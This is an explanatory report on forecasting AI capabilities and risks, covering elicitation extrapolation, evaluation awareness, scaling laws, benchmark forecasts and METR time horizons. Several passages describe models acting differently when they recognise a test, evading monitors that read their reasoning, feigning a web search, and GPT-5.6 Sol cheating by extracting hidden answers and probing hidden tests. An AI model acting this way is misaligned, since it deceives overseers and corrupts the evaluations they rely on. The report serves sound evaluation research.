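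This may be weak evidence of real power-seeking, since an assistant that chooses writing new policies over analysing old ones may just rate the first task as more useful. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Whether test queries resemble real ones

In these experiments, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, so the results show only that the line can be extended to more queries of the same kind, up to about a thousand times as many. Jones and colleagues think it could be extended to billions of queries, but that is at least a million times as many as in a test of 1,000.

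Queries could include a rare and much more dangerous kind that a small test gives no sign of. If one query in 50,000 is of this kind, a test of 900 has less than a 2% chance of including even one. The system that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code could have passed many tests in plain English, and the line through its scores might have looked straight.

Developers can make their tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of bad replies as the forecast. After the model's release, they applied the same grader to real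 conversations. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better on average than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

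Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This gives some support to the assumption that past queries resemble future ones, at least from one model to the next. Even forecasts from public conversations in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of only 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. The assumption is more likely to fail when a model can do something new and people start using it differently.

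But this method counts failures, so it works poorly for rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer could combine the two approaches by estimating elicitation probabilities for real conversations and fitting a line to the highest. Williams and colleagues instead suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

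OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast was for coding agents, which are harder to simulate than chatbots because they edit files and contact other computers. Letting an untested model do this for real could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of those files and computers. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

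### Attackers who learn

In the Anthropic experiments, a model wrote each attack query without seeing how earlier ones had done. A line fitted to those queries will underestimate the risk from real attackers, who improve as they go. The aggregate risk is also based on one reply per query. In the invented example, the worst of 90,000 queries has a 1 in 49 chance of getting a bad reply, but the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 is 87%.

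A developer could search for the worst queries directly, with a program that keeps improving its attacks. Jones and colleagues object that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. Their objection is strongest for accidents, where nobody is trying to make the model fail. A search is probably the better guide to the risk from determined attackers, who will also be searching for failures.

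Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing the forecast after release. The developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far to see how close the model had come to failing, and refit the line as attackers changed their methods. This would help more when attackers improve gradually than when they find a new trick that works the first time.

### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in real use. That assumption has become harder to defend. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts and found that it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

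A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests of alignment, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Later models seem to do this more. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it was set to reason at length.

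OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. OpenAI also found that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and graders often rely on that reasoning to detect deception. A forecaster may therefore find it harder to know when a model has noticed a test.

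Evaluation awareness biases a forecast only if it changes how the model acts. Anthropic found signs of awareness influencing a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

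*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

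Suppose a model is a fifth as likely to behave badly on each query in a test as it would be in real use, which is about the size of that effect. In the invented example, the worst of 90,000 queries would then have a 1 in 13 chance of getting a bad reply, instead of the forecast 1 in 49. A developer could correct for this if it knew the factor. But if a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, there would be no extremes to fit a line to. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

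Models are less likely to recognise a test when it is realistic. In the simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in ordinary tests. They measured this in chat, where a past conversation supplies nearly everything the model sees. Realistic tests are harder to build for the most dangerous behaviours, such as an attempt to escape a developer's control, because past traffic may contain few situations in which a model could have tried them.

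## Predicting the next model's test scores from earlier models

Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a forecaster has to predict its abilities by extending the pattern in earlier models' performance. This works best for the model's average error in predicting text, a quantity few users ever see.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a 1 in 8 chance would have a loss of log 8, or about 2.1. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used scaling law for the loss in 2022:

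L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, which developers estimate by training a series of small models. They can then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger, more expensive model. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many weights halves the error in the second term, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2.

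The loss is an average over every kind of text, from recipes to computer code. A model could get much better at finding software flaws while its loss barely changed, because very little of the text is about them. Risk forecasters need scores on particular tasks, which are harder to predict than the loss.

### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

If a task, such as breaking into a computer network, has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

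| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Scores on whole tasks would barely change as a model's reliability on each step rose from 70% to 80%, and would then climb steeply, even though scores on single steps would improve steadily throughout.

In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether models' abilities improve smoothly or suddenly as the models get larger. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Such jumps would be hard to forecast, because the smaller models' scores would show no sign of them. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps depended heavily on the choice of metric, and that performance that jumped suddenly on one metric could rise smoothly on another.

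Later work supports part of each position. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful choice of metrics removes some but not all of the irregularity. As models grow, performance on some tasks falls, or falls and then recovers.

A jump in success on the whole task can still be harmful even if a smoother metric shows steady progress. An attacker needs all 20 steps to work, so a forecaster has to convert the reliability per step into the chance of completing the task, and this magnifies errors. If she predicts 95% per step and the truth is 97%, she will forecast 36% for the task when the real figure is 54%. Multiplying the per-step rates also wrongly treats the steps as independent, so it underestimates a model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

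### From general ability to a particular score

Fitting a scaling law normally means training many models of different sizes, which outsiders can't afford. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that companies' model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. Scores on particular tasks followed smooth S-curves as models' general ability increased, including on several tasks that researchers had called emergent. From simpler tests without tools, they could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a model that works through a task using tools.

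In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, turned this idea into dated forecasts. They first predict the general ability of the best model at some future date, and then the benchmark score of a model with that ability:

z = c · t + d

y = σ(e · z + f), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the release date, z is general ability and y is the score. The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-curve that levels off at 100%. The straight line is fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. The S-curve is fitted to all models, which provides more data, on the expectation that weaker models show the same relationship between ability and score.

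They tried two measures of general ability. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Ruan and colleagues had found that it captured about 80%. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous replies. A lead of 100 Elo points means users are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

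With invented numbers, suppose the best model has an Elo of 1,300 and scores 40% on a hacking test, the top Elo rises by 10 points a month, and every 50 points double the odds of success:

- Elo in a year: 1,300 + 12 × 10 = 1,420
- Odds in a year: (40/60) × 2^(120/50) ≈ 3.5, which is a score of 78%

If Elo rose by only 7 points a month, the forecast would be 68%.

Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They also tried training compute in place of the release date, and predicting the score in one step without a measure of general ability. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points. (It is a root mean square, so large errors count more.)

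| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than training compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. The actual forecasts used release date and Elo because most companies no longer disclosed their training compute and Elo ratings were available for almost every frontier model.

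An error of 9.5 points is respectable, but some of the test periods were only two months long. The back-tests therefore provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts cover three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software, and Cybench consists of hacking exercises. RE-Bench measures research engineering in machine learning, where a score of 1 equals the performance of human experts.

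For each of the first two benchmarks, they made a low-elicitation forecast and a high-elicitation forecast. The low-elicitation forecast used only their own results from 17 models, which they had given a simple set of tools and at most 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores on public leaderboards, where agents often had more computing power and prompts written for that benchmark.

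| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | When a very strong score was expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

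The forecast dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are based on high elicitation. With low elicitation, models were not forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028.

Elicitation made a large difference on the software benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Pimpale and colleagues' low forecast for 2026 was 54%, which a well-equipped agent had already exceeded when they made it. As a prediction of what people would be able to do with AI, that figure was out of date from the start.

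By late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026). The high forecast was about 8 points above this and the low forecast 25 points below. An 8-point error is within the typical error of the back-tests, but it is large relative to the model's failure rate, which was 21% when the high forecast implied 13%. If a better set of tools had added a few points to the score, the high forecast would still have been slightly too high.

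Pimpale and colleagues had expected to underestimate progress, not overestimate it. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They warned that such models could improve faster than their curves predicted, since they had fitted the curves mostly to older models. Their forecast may have been too high because they assumed a perfect score was attainable. If a tenth of the tasks were faulty and no agent could pass them, scaling the curve down to a ceiling of 90% would lower the forecast from 87% to 78%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks in general.

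One result on one benchmark is little evidence for or against the method, which may do less well on hacking tests. The Cybench forecast implied a rise of 24 points in the 11 months after January 2026. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise, the score rose by 49 points between August and November 2025. That was a different test, so the result doesn't show whether the Cybench forecast is right, but a smooth curve fitted to earlier models' scores would be unlikely to predict such a fast rise.

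### How often single tasks follow a curve

Pimpale and colleagues chose popular benchmarks on which models had already made progress. Scores look much less predictable across a broader sample of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which researchers had tried to predict scores on 46 tasks from the pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to follow.

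Small changes in method could also alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found different trends on three. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down as the loss fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, even though both groups trained their models on the same text. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices.

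This doesn't prove that 61% of tasks are inherently unpredictable. On a reading comprehension test, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other study covered a wider range of losses and did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues say that their result concerns current practice and that better techniques may help. They advise researchers to check that a task scales predictably before relying on it.

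*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the more encouraging result that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. A company can use this result to plan its next model, but it is less useful to outsiders comparing models from several companies, each with its own training data.

### Merging many tests into one index

The average score over many tasks is easier to predict than the score on any one of them. If the forecasts for 40 tasks are each off by about 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will be off by about 10/√40, or 1.6 points. Errors that affect all the tasks at once don't cancel out.

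A plain average of benchmarks would not work for long, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. No single set of tests is informative about both a model from 2023 and one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore links tests through the models that took them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method.

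The index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard version, the chance of success on a test is

σ(a · (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Take three imaginary models, with a set to 1 for simplicity:

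| | Old model | Middle model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 60% | 95% | not taken |
| Hard test | not taken | 10% | 60% |

Going from 60% to 95% on the easy test corresponds to a gain of 2.5 units of ability, and going from 10% to 60% on the hard test corresponds to a gain of 2.6. The new model is therefore about 5.1 units above the old one, although the two models have no test in common.

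Epoch AI then rescales the units. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that the tests cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. The points have no meaning outside this scale, so a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work or danger.

With this method, ability rises in a nearly straight line over time. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the trend is not built into the method.

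### A trend that changed once already

The top score began rising faster in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A forecaster who had extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have expected a top score of about 144 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about 19 points higher, which is nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Combining tests into an index reduces the effect of quirks in any single test, but a change that improves scores on most of the tests together can still throw off the forecast.

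Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It used four measures of progress: the index, a mathematics index, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the length of tasks that models can complete. On all but the machine-learning problems, progress had sped up, and the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

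This comparison somewhat favours the two lines, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models would matter. In the summer of 2024, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because they didn't exist yet. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise rate of growth. They also caution that the three measures that sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

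Epoch AI fitted its current trend to scores from 1 September 2026 and extended it to the end of the year. The trend gives 165.3 for 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put the model at 166, almost exactly on the trend.

A model released two months later scored well above the line. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief*. The line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. At 14 points a year, the line does not reach 174 until about April 2027.

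Even if the trend hasn't changed, about one new record in twenty should land above the top of such an interval, so a single score at its edge is weak evidence of another acceleration. GPT-6.2 Astra joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later in November, which makes a fluke less likely. But scores also change as Epoch AI updates its estimates. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026), also called *The Epoch Brief*. If all the top scores have risen by two points since September, Claude Fable 5.2 was four points above the trend instead of six. We will need several more releases to tell whether the trend has steepened again, for instance because AI is speeding up AI research.

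### What an index leaves out

A single overall score can hide large differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics with 170 points but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The software engineering comparison is presumably more relevant to the risk of hacking.

High test scores don't guarantee good work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

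To predict a particular danger from the index, a forecaster needs something like the S-curve that Pimpale and colleagues used. Fitting that curve requires a test that some models already pass some of the time. Suppose a hacking test has 40 tasks and a model has a 2% chance of solving each. It will fail all 40 about 45% of the time, and weaker models will nearly always score zero. With hardly any scores above zero, the forecaster can't tell where the curve becomes steep. She may be confident that the next model will be more capable in general and still not know whether it will solve 5% of the tasks or half of them.

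## METR's time horizon and the extrapolation of a trend

Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, so no one can infer from a forecast of 170 points what a model will be able to do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR published its first chart of time horizons in March 2025, and forecasters have since extended the trend line to predict when models will do a day's, a week's or a month's work without help.

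### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years of experience on average attempt the tasks, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.

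Models then get the same instructions, and each model makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, which gives the time horizon:

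h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Take an invented model with α = 4.14 and β = 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Its 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. The shorter figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work, though an attacker who can try many times may care more about the longer one.

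To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits a line:

log₂ h₅₀ = c + T/d

T is the release date in months, c is a constant and d is the doubling time. Only this last step uses the dates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that METR therefore observed the exponential growth rather than building it into the measure.

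The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model works on them, and models usually finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Task lengths are based on the time a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project would need, so someone who knows it well would often be faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

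### Three published doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR was fairly confident that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year. METR wrote that if the trend lasted another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and increased their number from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave the same long-run doubling time of about seven months (196 days). For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time was 131 days (about 4.3 months), with an interval from 107 to 161 days.

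On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, citing a report in The Information.

These figures cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't by themselves show a steady acceleration. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. So about half of the drop from 196 days to 131 came from leaving out older models, and most of the other half came from revising the tasks. The revision cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty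 from the old ones.

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Carrying that forward 13 months gives:

| Doubling time | Calculation | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 × 2^(13/7) | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | 5 × 2^(13/4.3) | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5 × 2^(13/3.6) | 61 hours |

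A forecaster in January 2026 could not have known the third rate, but she could have used an even faster one that METR had already published, a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. That rate would have given about 110 hours, but it was based on only a few models.

The starting point was uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so even if the seven-month doubling time were exactly right, the forecast for December 2026 could range from 10 to 44 hours.

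### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

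By 5 March Cotra considered this guess much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally and paid more attention to individual tasks. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She found it hard to believe that after ten more months of progress, models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

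METR staff had faced the same difficulty in an informal poll about the end of 2026. The question applied only if METR was still reporting a measure comparable to its current one.

The November update supports Cotra's change of mind. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. OpenAI released that model in early September, so the horizon had reached the top of Cotra's January range almost four months early. All three rates in the table would have been too slow, since they give 13, 22 and 30 hours for that date. But "about a week" is a rounded figure from a news report, and METR measured it on a different set of tasks from the one that gave five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is precise enough to rule out the seven-month line, but not to show whether 3.6 or 4.3 months was the better choice.

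Cotra's second guess may prove too high by METR's measure. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September becomes about 85 hours at the end of December. METR's 2025 projection for week-long tasks did better than her first guess, partly because its range was so wide, but models reached that length about six months before the earliest date in its range, March 2027.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days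 in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without the jump the arguments had suggested.

Reinforcement learning may well have also produced some of the acceleration that Cotra underestimated a few months later. Knowing why a trend might steepen was therefore of limited use in predicting when it would steepen.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimate of a model's time horizon is most certain when the model fails about half of the tasks near that length. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond them.

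Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model with β = 0.6 solves 70% of them. Each doubling in length lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.6, so the curve reaches 50% at:

16 × 2^(log(0.7/0.3)/0.6) ≈ 43 hours

If the model solves 80% instead, the horizon is 79 hours. With ten tasks of that length, one more success nearly doubles it. An error in β also has a larger effect the further the curve extends.

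METR's tasks had this problem by early 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other times were estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate or a similar substitute for 29% of all the tasks because it had too few valid human times.

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes nearly 16 months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

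Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing four people on one month-long task would take about 640 hours of expert work, and some of them would fail. Estimating the time takes less work, though a person who has never done a task may badly misjudge how long it takes.

Cotra raises the more basic problem that long projects can usually be broken into parts. A programmer fixing one bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, so ten people could not usefully split an hour of that work. But a team can easily divide a month-long software project, and would usually finish it sooner that way. METR's own rules count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a year-long project is really a collection of two-week tasks, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to do the whole project.

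In that case the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra doubts that dividing projects will fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared understanding that nobody writes down. Working out how to divide a six-month project might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would reduce the measured length of tasks that are easy to divide.

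### What to do about cheating

Models can also pass a task by cheating. In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than it had detected in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set of tools. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

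The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. The last column shows the doubling time each figure would imply, starting from a horizon of five hours in November 2025.

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 6 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1.8 months |
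| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | 1.2 months or less |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this rule puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

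For forecasts of harm, none of the three rules is clearly right. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes some of the skills a hacker needs, so someone forecasting what models can do would not want to record it simply as a failure. Someone forecasting how models tend to behave would want to count the cheating separately. METR also thinks the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and exact wording of a task, which makes it harder to compare models tested in different ways.

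METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best judgement available. But METR was using the trend to help interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend, so it could have dismissed a real jump in ability as an artefact of cheating.

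### Whether all doublings are alike

METR's chart gives equal space to each doubling of the time horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique from August 2026, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units, the way temperature has degrees Celsius. Without such units, nobody can tell whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

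Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this claim on METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and is the same for every model. The curve that fitted best was nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for a model. Their approach also predicted results that they had held back from the fitting better than METR's formula did.

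This affects how much forecasters should infer from progress between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. The whole flat stretch lies between those two horizons, so part of the fifteenfold increase may have been easy to achieve.

But the fast trend doesn't depend on that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling time of about 3.7 months. Two models with wide confidence intervals are weak evidence, but both lie above the flat part.

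Another check concerned the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in these times, for failed human attempts, and for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

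The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is too short by a factor k, then every horizon is too, and

log₂(k · h) = log₂ k + log₂ h

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down on a log scale but leaves its slope the same. When growth is fast, such an error also changes forecast dates only slightly. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would be off by only four or five months.

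An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. This could happen if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for a typical professional, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this because METR had not published the necessary data.

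### Work that is hard to check

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can score, and progress may be slower on other work. Epoch AI gave a similar caution about its own measures. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

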